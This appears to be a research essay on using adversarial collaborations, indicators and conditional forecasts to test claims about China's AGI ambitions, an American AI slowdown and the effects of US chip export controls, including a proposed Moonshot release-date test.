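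Their best exchange is about chips. The Believer claims that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls did not prevent it. The Skeptic replies that China lacked people willing to bet on AGI more than it lacked chips, since it added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small sites, many of which were underused.

The author finds the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, because China had no central AGI project and senior officials showed no clear sign of expecting AGI soon. The author adds that the question wrongly treats China as one actor, when some founders dream of AGI but policymakers want practical results.

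This is a useful summary of the arguments, but it isn't an adversarial collaboration. One person wrote both parts and the verdict, so the Believer could only make points that had occurred to the author. A real believer might have asked how many of the million chips were good enough to train a large model, or whether their owners would have given them up. Instead, the Believer moves on to China's investment in chip factories. Real opponents are harder to predict. The effect of filler categories in the Linda experiments surprised both Kahneman and Hertwig, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought Scott Alexander's careful rebuttal had largely missed their point.

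The two characters also never say what would change their minds, and they make no checkable predictions. The author comes closer at the end, suggesting that China's behaviour would have changed if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" and altered their public tone. Testing this would require defining "radically" and setting a deadline.

Two specialists could still save time by starting from the debate, each marking where their own character gave in too easily. The teams in the study of minority overestimation similarly started from lists of claims that language models had extracted.

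### Which China, what AGI and what kind of race?

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian uses a Shanghai bar called AGI Bar to show that the word's popularity proves nothing about national strategy. Qian recommends first asking what someone means by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

"China" could mean the Politburo, the ministries and local governments that carry out its policies, or the companies. They influence one another, but they don't always want or know the same things. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, writes that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before it became famous in January 2025. His essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) describes Chinese labs as competing mainly with each other, though he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest.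 According to Qian, academics and state-backed labs present AGI research as a contribution to the government's programme for applying AI. An AGI project may therefore be described in documents as an industrial one, and a company may talk about AGI mainly to attract investors.

AGI also means different things in the two countries. American labs mostly expect to reach it through software that writes code and conducts AI research. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence also needs a body, so that it can learn by acting in the physical world. Zhang Bo, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, puts robots that interact with the physical world at the last stage on the way to AGI. But an official may fund the same robots only out of worry about a shrinking workforce. The two sides of a test would do better to replace the term with a specific ability, such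 as doing virtually all office work as well as a trained person.

Racing can mean wanting AGI, trying to build it before the United States does, or giving up other things to get it sooner. Jamestown's documents mostly support the first meaning. People in Washington who talk about a race usually mean something closer to the third, which is also the easiest to test. Jamestown's claim that research and everyday use support each other could explain almost any mixture of the two. But a chip training a new model can't run a hospital's software at the same time, so when chips are scarce, officials have to choose between research and everyday use.

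These distinctions might resolve much of the disagreement. Both sides could probably accept that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and that some local governments fund research under that name. The remaining question would be whether the central leadership puts AGI ahead of other uses of AI when the two compete.

### Six things to watch

The indicators below could be a starting point for that question. Neither side has agreed to them, and real opponents would want to change the thresholds. Each has a deadline of 31 December 2028.

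| Indicator | What believers in a race should predict | What doubters should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | The state makes several data-centre operators give one lab enough chips for China's largest training run | Pooled chips go to many users |
| A central programme | Beijing funds an AGI programme with its own budget of at least $10 billion a year | AGI research stays inside broader programmes |
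| Secrecy | The state stops leading labs from publishing their methods and best models | Leading labs go on publishing |
| Foreign chips | Beijing lets the labs buy the best chips Washington will sell, even if Chinese chipmakers lose orders | Beijing keeps limiting purchases to protect its chipmakers |
| Official targets | The annual work report sets a measurable goal for AGI | The report omits AGI or only encourages research |
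| Chips inside companies | Leading labs move chips from paying customers to research and training | Customers use a growing share |

The wording of the first indicator matters because China already pools compute. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains that a national network is meant to send work to underused data centres to get more out of the country's existing chips. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, notes that the Five-Year Plan also explores "ultra-large" clusters. Only a pool that serves one lab for months would suggest a race, because a pool that gives thousands of small firms a few hours each spreads AI through the economy.

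The evidence on foreign chips so far favours the doubters. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to help its own chip industry, according to Brookings. Graylin adds that Chinese firms needed government approval to buy the chips, and that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that Nvidia had sold none. A believer could reply that a country preparing for a long race would accept a delay to free itself from American suppliers. That is reasonable, but someone who also says the race will be over by 2028 can't make that argument. Believers would therefore have to say beforehand how long they expect the race to last.

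The signals on secrecy are mixed. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from 7 July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Ten days later, Xi promoted open-source technology at a conference in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). Regulators might also limit foreign access to a model because it is good at hacking, so the indicator covers research methods as well as models.

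Targets in the government work report would be the easiest to check, but a government can announce a target without acting on it. How companies divide their chips would be more revealing but much harder to find out. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly traded, so their accounts may help somewhat.

Licensing would be a poor indicator of whether China is racing, because both sides should expect it to continue. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to open it to the public. The Skeptic takes this as evidence that Beijing is not racing. But the licence concerned public release, and a government could delay chatbots for the public while urging labs to build stronger models in private.

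Before the test began, each side would give its odds on every indicator and say how much each result would change its view. The large pooled training run would be a good crux if, for example, a believer put its chance at 40%, a doubter put it at 5%, and both would regard it as strong evidence of a race.

### Would an American slowdown hand China the lead?

According to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge over China. Leavy made a similar criticism of Anthropic's plan.

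Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then setting common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating with governments such as China's. He had not proposed a moratorium, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explicitly rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He and Johnson may therefore both oppose a moratorium and disagree only about whether to slow progress.

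Participants would need to agree on what counts as a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts, and complains that Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about the danger of losing it. A slightly better model does not automatically make a country stronger in war or industry. Forecasters could estimate who will have the better model, but that would not resolve Bauschard's objections.

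Another question is whether China would slow down too. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries less about AI escaping control than about people using it to tear society apart. However, Trump said after meeting Xi in November that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's account of the meeting gave little more detail.

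Graylin says the claim that "if we slow down, China won't" has no basis in fact, because China regulates AI heavily and restricts its own labs' chip purchases. He is right that Beijing sometimes puts other goals ahead of speed. But it restricted those purchases to help Chinese chipmakers, which does not show that it would slow down if the United States did. Gao's remarks suggest that it might not. Amodei's plan also keeps the export controls, which gives Beijing a reason to see it as an attempt to hold China back.

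The effect of a slowdown also depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American progress. They may train on the outputs of American models or copy ideas that American labs have shown to work. *America First* (2026), an essay on a slowdown by American labs alone, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models.

As a simplified example, suppose America leads by six months, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and American labs work at half speed for a year. The labs would make six months' worth of normal progress in that year.

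| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Chinese progress during the year | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months' worth | None |
| Half | 9 months' worth | 3 months |
| All | 6 months' worth | 6 months |

Critics of a slowdown tend to assume something like the first row, and the essay raises the possibility of something like the last. It also points out that companies could slow their model releases more than their internal research, which would help preserve the lead.

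The starting gap also matters, and Graylin puts it at only two or three months in 2026. He offers this as a reason to stop treating AI as a race. But if he is right and Chinese labs don't depend on American ones, American labs would lose their lead after about five months at half speed. His figure therefore gives some support to people who oppose slowing down.

Conditional forecasts could address several parts of this dispute:

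- the chance that a Chinese model tops a named ranking at the end of 2028 if American labs adopt a common speed limit and China does not;
- the same chance if China adopts a matching limit;
- the chance that Beijing adopts one within a year of an American law;
- how much later Chinese labs release their next models if American labs hold theirs back for three months.

The last is the most promising, because companies release models often and researchers might find several delays to compare. In the others, as is usual with conditional questions, the condition can imply more than the policy it names. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considers major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely until there has been a serious incident. A forecaster asked to suppose an American speed limit may therefore also assume that a disaster led to it, and that disaster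 might have frightened Beijing as well. The question should specify whether such an incident has happened.

### Secrecy, deception and changing intentions

Even if a crash programme were secret, a large one would be hard to hide completely. It would need a great many chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of skilled researchers, some of whom would stop publishing. A lack of such signs should count against a race, and the two sides should agree in advance on how much. Otherwise, those who believe China is racing could repeat Team B's mistake of treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

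This reply is weaker for small projects. If DeepSeek could surprise its own government, a small but capable lab could surprise foreign observers. The indicators would probably detect a national mobilisation but could miss a breakthrough by a few hundred people.

A counter-report could help because a government could give the second team classified evidence that an open collaboration could not use. Team B had such access and still misjudged Soviet intentions, so a new team should concentrate on where the chips are and who is using them. Another team could help without classified evidence by recording whether each of Jamestown's sources refers to AGI, only mentions general-purpose models, or mentions neither.

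Officials can also deceive by publishing misleading statements, even when they aren't hiding anything physical. When the Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang saying that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", the Believer dismisses it, perhaps correctly, as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Americans. The best response is to rely on choices that require Beijing to give something up, such as refusing good foreign chips or taking compute away from profitable companies. Instructions to China's own officials also deserve more weight than speeches to foreigners, since a government that misled its ministries about its priorities would have trouble carrying them out.

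Costly choices can also mislead if Beijing knows which ones foreigners are watching. The organisers could give a few indicators to the arbiter in confidence and publish them only after the deadline. Outsiders would have to trust the arbiter until then, but Beijing could not easily adjust its behaviour to suit the test.

The hardest objection is that China's intentions may depend on what America does. Chinese leaders might start their own race if they saw Washington racing for a decisive advantage, and they might relax or try to overtake it if they saw it slow down. Jamestown and The Wire China could therefore both be right, but about different years. The claim that China is racing could be false in 2025 and become true in 2027, partly because Americans had acted as though it were already true.

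The test's questions would therefore have to specify dates. The two sides could repeat their forecasts every six months and make some of them conditional on American policy, such as a large government AGI programme or a joint agreement on limits. If believers and doubters both began to see a race soon after one of these events, that would be worth knowing, but with only one country to observe, they could not be sure that the event caused it.

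## Could they test what export controls have done?

Opponents could test part of what the controls have done. They could find out whether a new rule cuts the computing power available to Chinese labs and, with less certainty, whether that loss delays their models. But nobody can observe the chip industry that China would have built without the controls, and no measurement can establish how much a delay is worth to a government. The best opportunity so far is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, because it closed a large loophole on a known date and people familiar with one Chinese company have said how long a delay the company expects.

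### Four claims in one argument

People who ask whether the controls "work" usually have several claims in mind:

| Claim | What people can measure | What they have to infer or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Controls reduce China's compute | Chip sales, rentals, prices and data centres | How many chips China would otherwise have |
| Less compute slows Chinese models | Release dates and test scores | How good the models would have been with more chips |
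| Controls speed up Chinese chipmaking | Factory output, chip quality and investment | How hard Beijing would have pushed anyway |
| The gain outweighs the cost | American firms' lost sales | How to weigh security against money, and the next few years against later ones |

Testing the first three claims requires estimating what would have happened without the controls. This is easiest for compute, because researchers can compare a company's access shortly before and after a rule changes, and hardest for chipmaking, where the effects take years to appear.

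Feith and Chan agree that the controls hold Chinese labs back now. Their dispute is over chipmaking, the claim with the worst evidence.

Whether the controls' benefits outweigh their drawbacks depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. In an essay defending its scenario's treatment of China, the AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when China would still be short of chips. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s instead. It thought China might make significant amounts of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement was mediocre, but that strict enforcement that also covered key equipment might delay this until the late 2030s.

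Two people could therefore accept all these dates and still disagree about the policy, because one expects AGI in 2028 and the other in 2040. They would learn more from each other by discussing AI timelines than by arguing about Huawei. Even if they agreed on the timeline, one might care more about American chipmakers' income or about relations with Beijing, and forecasts can't resolve a difference in priorities.

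### Three exchanges that stopped short of a test

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published a pair of opposing essays on export controls. Macchiavelli, a finance professor, argued in *Back & Forth 5* that the controls may do more harm than good. He cited Crosignani and colleagues (2024), who found that American firms lose revenue, profit and stock-market value when the US government restricts their Chinese customers. He added that Chinese firms evade the controls through front companies, and that the controls may push China to innovate faster.

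He admitted that there was "little to no empirical evidence" on how large that last effect is, and offered two anecdotes. Huawei launched a phone with advanced chips in 2023, and DeepSeek later produced competitive AI with a fraction of the usual compute. The phone suggests Chinese chipmaking has improved, while DeepSeek's model suggests a lab can manage with less compute. Neither shows that the controls caused the improvement.

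Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman replied for CSIS that controls should be judged by whether they raise costs and slow China down. They said Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips. Like Feith, they argued that the controls did not start Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency.

This exchange got further than most, because both sides recognised that they lacked evidence about what would have happened without the controls and agreed that Washington should set clear goals. Girishankar and Borman called for metrics to judge the controls' effect but did not propose any. Neither side estimated how many months the controls had set China back, and Macchiavelli did not get a second turn.

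Open to Debate's *The Hopkins Forum* (2025), held with Johns Hopkins University and released on 14 May 2025, asked "Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?" Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund and Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, argued yes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, and Susan Thornton, a former diplomat, argued no. The question combines several of the claims in the table. Someone might think controls slow China a good deal and still answer no, because they expect clever engineering to make up the difference. The question also had no deadline and no measure of "outpace", so either team could reconcile almost anything that has happened since with its position.

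The University of Chicago's Clark Center put more precise statements to a panel of leading American economists and weighted each answer by the economist's confidence in it. Clark Center's *Chip War* reports the results:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls will contribute substantially to keeping US dominance in the chip industry over ten years | Fewer than disagreed | 57% | More than agreed |
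| Controls will substantially raise China's presence in the industry over ten years | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| In ten years, historians will judge that current US sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs in critical sectors substantially improved the median American's welfare | | | 80% |

These answers were about the chip industry over ten years. An economist could expect China to make far more chips within a decade and still think the controls will slow its AI models in 2027. Iván Werning of MIT, for example, thought the controls probably help in the short term but was much less sure about their effect over a decade.

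The economists' comments, which the Clark Center published, are more useful than the vote totals. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale had been sceptical until her own research convinced her that past controls had slowed China. She added that if China does come to dominate the industry, it will be despite the controls. David Autor of MIT thought the controls had already set China on an irreversible course. Anil Kashyap of Chicago expected China's presence to grow anyway, which made it hard to credit or blame American policy. Goldberg and Autor could have made a good adversarial pair, but the survey did not let them question each other. The economists also voted on whether they agreed with each statement instead of giving probabilities, so nobody will be able to score them in ten years.

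### What the figures on compute show

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. It tentatively estimated that export controls had raised the price of compute in China by about 60%. It also cited public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025.

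The last two figures suggest that the controls explain only part of the gap. A buyer who spends a quarter as much and pays 60% more gets about 16% as much compute. Without the extra cost, the same money would buy 25% as much, so most of the difference would remain. But the controls may also have reduced spending, since companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them.

Later estimates of the American advantage are larger. Parrack (2026) put it at nine to one in October in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang put it at about seven to one in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. These estimates may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish that the advantage grew from five to one in 2024 and then shrank within weeks. For example, a Chinese company may rent American chips in Malaysia, and an analyst could count those as Chinese, Malaysian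 or American compute.

The gap between manufacturers is even larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. This comparison overstates China's disadvantage in AI, because Chinese labs also use Nvidia's chips.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. They worked out how much power the buildings could use by counting the cooling units visible in satellite photographs. They used Huawei's past sales to estimate which chips were inside.

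They estimated the Chinese site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips), or about 7% of Colossus 2's. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so even at the top of the range the Chinese site would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye think two others probably match or slightly exceed it. The comparison also leaves out the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weakness to the controls, but satellite photographs cannot show how good its chips would have been without the controls.

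### How far behind are China's models?

Wang estimates that American labs lead Chinese labs by six to nine months, while Graylin estimates two or three. To measure the lag, researchers usually choose a test, note when an American model first reached a certain score, and count the months until a Chinese model matched it. The result depends on the test and on whether the Chinese lab used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation may raise a model's scores on some tests more than its general ability.

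A lag measured in months can also shrink without China closing the gap in ability. Suppose a Chinese model matches what American labs had eight months ago. If American progress had been twice as fast over that period, the same difference in ability would be a lag of only four months.

A country's share of compute also does not directly determine how far it lags. The AI Futures Project expected China to trail by only three to six months through 2028, despite having a fifth as many chips as America, because many companies in each country split the chips. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. If Beijing concentrated two thirds of China's chips in one project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, not far behind the leading American company. A shorter lag could therefore mean either that the controls had failed or that they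 were working but China had concentrated its chips.

### The rule of November 2026

For years, a Chinese lab that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

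The loophole became very large. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Because the report appeared three weeks before Washington announced the new rule, it also gives a rough baseline for what might have happened without the rule.

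Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US rules use for chips. A January rule from BIS (2026) put Nvidia's H200 below 21,000 units, so it would take more than 570 of them to reach the limit. A leading lab needs many thousands of chips to train a model, and it can't easily avoid the limit by spreading its work over several small sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

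Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the rule. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. It set no target for slowing Chinese models, so the rule could achieve its stated purpose even if no Chinese lab fell behind schedule.

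Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is a good test subject because it seems to have relied on foreign chips. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models, according to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that the company was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November. When Washington announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

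The prediction comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success forces cap*), so its next major model would normally appear around mid-January 2027. If the gap grew to a year or more, the model would appear in mid-July 2027 or later.

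This is only a prediction, and the people making it may have reasons to skew it. A company considering a stock-market listing might want investors to expect a delay and then be pleasantly surprised. Moonshot has also existed only since 2023, so its "usual" interval between releases is based on very few of them.

### Rules for settling the question

The main question could be: "Will Moonshot release its next flagship model after 15 April 2027?" That date is nine months after K3, halfway between the usual interval and the doubled one. The two sides would also need rules like these, which they would probably want to revise:

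1. A flagship is a model that Moonshot trains from scratch and presents as its most capable. An improved version of K3 does not count.
2. Moonshot releases the model on the first day that ordinary customers can use it. A demonstration or a waiting list does not count.
3. The model must beat K3 by an agreed margin on an independent index that both sides choose beforehand.
4. By 30 June 2027, three judges decide whether Moonshot has lost its foreign compute, meaning that it has less than a tenth of what it rented in early November 2026. Each side picks one judge, and those two pick the third.
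5. If Washington withdraws or suspends the rule before 15 April, the question is void.
6. Both sides answer the same question about the flagship after that, again with a limit of nine months between releases.

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, shows why the first rule is necessary. In November 2026 it had planned to release GLM-5.5, a flagship with about three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it had not done so by the 26th. On the 23rd it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. Anyone counting all releases would have missed the delay. The third rule covers a similar problem, in which a company short of chips stays on schedule by training a weaker model.

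The fourth rule is the hardest to apply. The judges could use licensing decisions, statements from data-centre operators, news reports and, if Moonshot goes public, its prospectus. They might still be unable to tell, and would then have to leave that question unresolved.

The sixth rule matters because Moonshot could have done much of the work on its next model before the rule took effect, and existing suppliers can keep serving it until February. A flagship model released in January would be weak evidence that the rule had failed. The model after it would be a better test, though the result might not come until 2028.

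### What each side should predict

Critics of the controls don't all predict the same result. Some think that Chinese companies will get the chips anyway, while others, like Chan, think that the controls work for now but help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. A test therefore needs at least three sets of predictions:

| Question | Controls slow China | Controls leak | Controls backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
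| Does Moonshot lose its foreign compute by 30 June 2027? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does its next flagship come after 15 April 2027? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do most leading Chinese labs train their flagships mainly on Chinese chips by the end of 2028? | No | No | Yes |

Nobody has agreed to these predictions, but Feith's testimony fits the first set and Chan's comments fit the last. The economist William Nordhaus, who told the Clark Center that America could hardly prevent leakage for more than a few years, comes closest to the middle one. A late flagship would count against people who think the controls leak, but it would not help settle the disagreement between Feith and Chan.

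Asking about access separately from the release date can also show what a disagreement is about. Suppose a supporter puts the chance that Moonshot loses its foreign compute at 60% and a critic puts it at 20%. Both think the flagship has an 85% chance of being late if Moonshot loses that compute and a 30% chance if it keeps it. The supporter's overall chance of a late flagship is then 63% and the critic's is 41%. The gap comes entirely from their disagreement about whether Washington will enforce its rule, though it could look like a disagreement about whether chips matter.

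### What else could change the date

American AI companies cracked down on distillation in the same months that Washington tightened its chip rules, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes, so it is hard to attribute a delay to either. One of the Business Times' sources blamed GLM-5.5's lateness partly on better safeguards against distillation, and also said the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

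Organisers could deal with this by comparing Chinese labs that rented many chips abroad with labs that trained mainly on chips inside China. The distillation crackdown affects both groups, but the rule directly affects only the first. If the labs that had relied on chips abroad fell five months behind schedule and the others fell two months behind, the rule would be the likely cause of the three-month difference. This would probably understate the rule's effect, because labs that lose access to chips abroad will compete for chips in China, which would slow the second group too. There are also so few leading labs that one company's bad luck could decide the result.

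Moonshot's next model, K4, might have been late even without the rule. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that K4 would be much larger than K3. A larger model usually takes longer to train on the same number of chips. K3's popularity may also leave fewer chips for training K4. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers that month because it was short of computing power. Both sides should therefore say beforehand when they would expect K4 without the rule.

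Smuggling could hide the rule's effect. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 servers with chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell there, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which makes 256 chips, or about 640 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. That is less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. One such deal would hardly matter, but nobody knows how many others there are.

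Prices may help show how much smuggling offsets the rule. If the rule is cutting off Chinese labs, smuggled chips should become more expensive in China while rents fall in the countries where those labs used to rent chips. According to the Business Times, renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 by late November, as Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. That fits the prediction, but a 7% fall over a few weeks could have many causes.

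Huawei could replace some of the lost compute, though probably not quickly. Cottier and Bye estimate that it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equal to about 690,000 H100s. Replacing the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were using abroad would take another 1.3 million Ascend chips. Beijing could also let in more of the H200s that Washington has been willing to license since January. If Moonshot then finished on time, the rule would have done little damage, but supporters could still say the wider controls would have worked if Washington had not relaxed them.

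Weak enforcement is both a confounder and part of what people disagree about. The rule applies only when a supplier knows who will use the chips, which may encourage suppliers not to ask. BIS can also grant licences, and Girishankar and Borman worried that Washington was already bargaining with the controls in trade talks. If Moonshot keeps its foreign compute and releases K4 on time, that will show that the rule was weak or poorly enforced. Critics would be wrong to conclude from it that Chinese labs can do without the chips.

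### Testing the effect on Chinese chipmaking

The Moonshot test can't settle whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Even if most Chinese labs were training on Chinese chips by 2028, Feith could say that Beijing had planned this all along and point to its limits on H200 imports.

One partial solution is to compare China's progress with the targets Beijing published before the main controls began in October 2022. If Chinese firms had been missing those targets and then started to exceed them, that would support Chan. If they kept missing them by about as much as before, that would support Feith. A second approach is to compare technologies that Washington restricts with similar ones it does not. If the controls spur Chinese firms on, investment after 2022 should have grown faster in the restricted technologies.

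Both comparisons are flawed, because governments tend to set targets for political reasons and the US government restricted the technologies that were hardest to copy. Slow progress in those technologies might only show how difficult they are. Somala and Bye think that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch Nvidia, because the controls limit the main ways it could increase its output. Chan could accept that forecast and still argue that Huawei would have been even further behind without the controls.

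## How should such a test be run, and when would a simpler method do?

An adversarial collaboration is worth running when informed people would draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as they do about Beijing's intentions. Many claims about dates and quantities don't need one. Spending a day with a few experts, asking a crowd of forecasters or checking how long a similar project took may be enough, if both sides accept the question.

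A simpler method can save a lot of time. A devil's advocate may need only an afternoon. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI risk together spent about 1,200 hours on it, or 150 working days, judging by their median hours and not counting the staff's time.

### Devil's advocates

Management researchers have tested devil's advocacy mostly on business problems, in which a group reads about a company and recommends a strategy. In devil's advocacy, part of the group attacks the plan that the rest propose. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. A consensus group talks until everyone can accept the same plan.

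In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus. Groups using either of the first two methods made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept the decision, which matters to an official who needs colleagues to carry out the plan.

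Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) used new data to explain the difference in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*. The groups that argued produced significantly better work than their average member, while the consensus groups did not. Argument seems to help a group use what its members already know, but it can't supply facts that none of them has. A devil's advocate would therefore be of limited help to officials who know little about China.

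*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984) describes earlier findings on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry as conflicting. In its own experiment, the results depended on whether people read the arguments or watched them on video. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's unchallenged plan, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summed up the research more favourably, crediting both techniques with an improvement. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers, who are closer to the people who make such decisions, but this was also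 a laboratory study.

It also seems to matter whether critics believe their own criticism. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with their group to people who only played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate tested. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held.

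None of these studies shows that a devil's advocate would make a forecast about Beijing more accurate. Using one suits a memo that has to go out tomorrow, and a colleague who really doubts the memo would be a better choice than one the boss picks to object.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and also included members of the public. These were some of the answers:

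| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI has an even chance of handling eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI will handle with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's expected impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale: summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same: spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

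On the impact scale, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Between the two waves, 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

The superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did and put AGI slightly earlier, at 2047 rather than 2050. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts. On timing, at least, the two groups had drawn close without an organised debate. A panel can record such a shift but can't easily explain it. The convergence doesn't settle the dispute over AI risk, since the two sides in 2023 already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century.

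Both groups may still be too cautious. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. That was close to what the median forecaster expected by the end of December.

The AGI question shows another limit of panels. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. But the panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it happens. Forecasting expert opinion is convenient when nobody can agree on a test, but the panel could be wrong about whether AGI exists.

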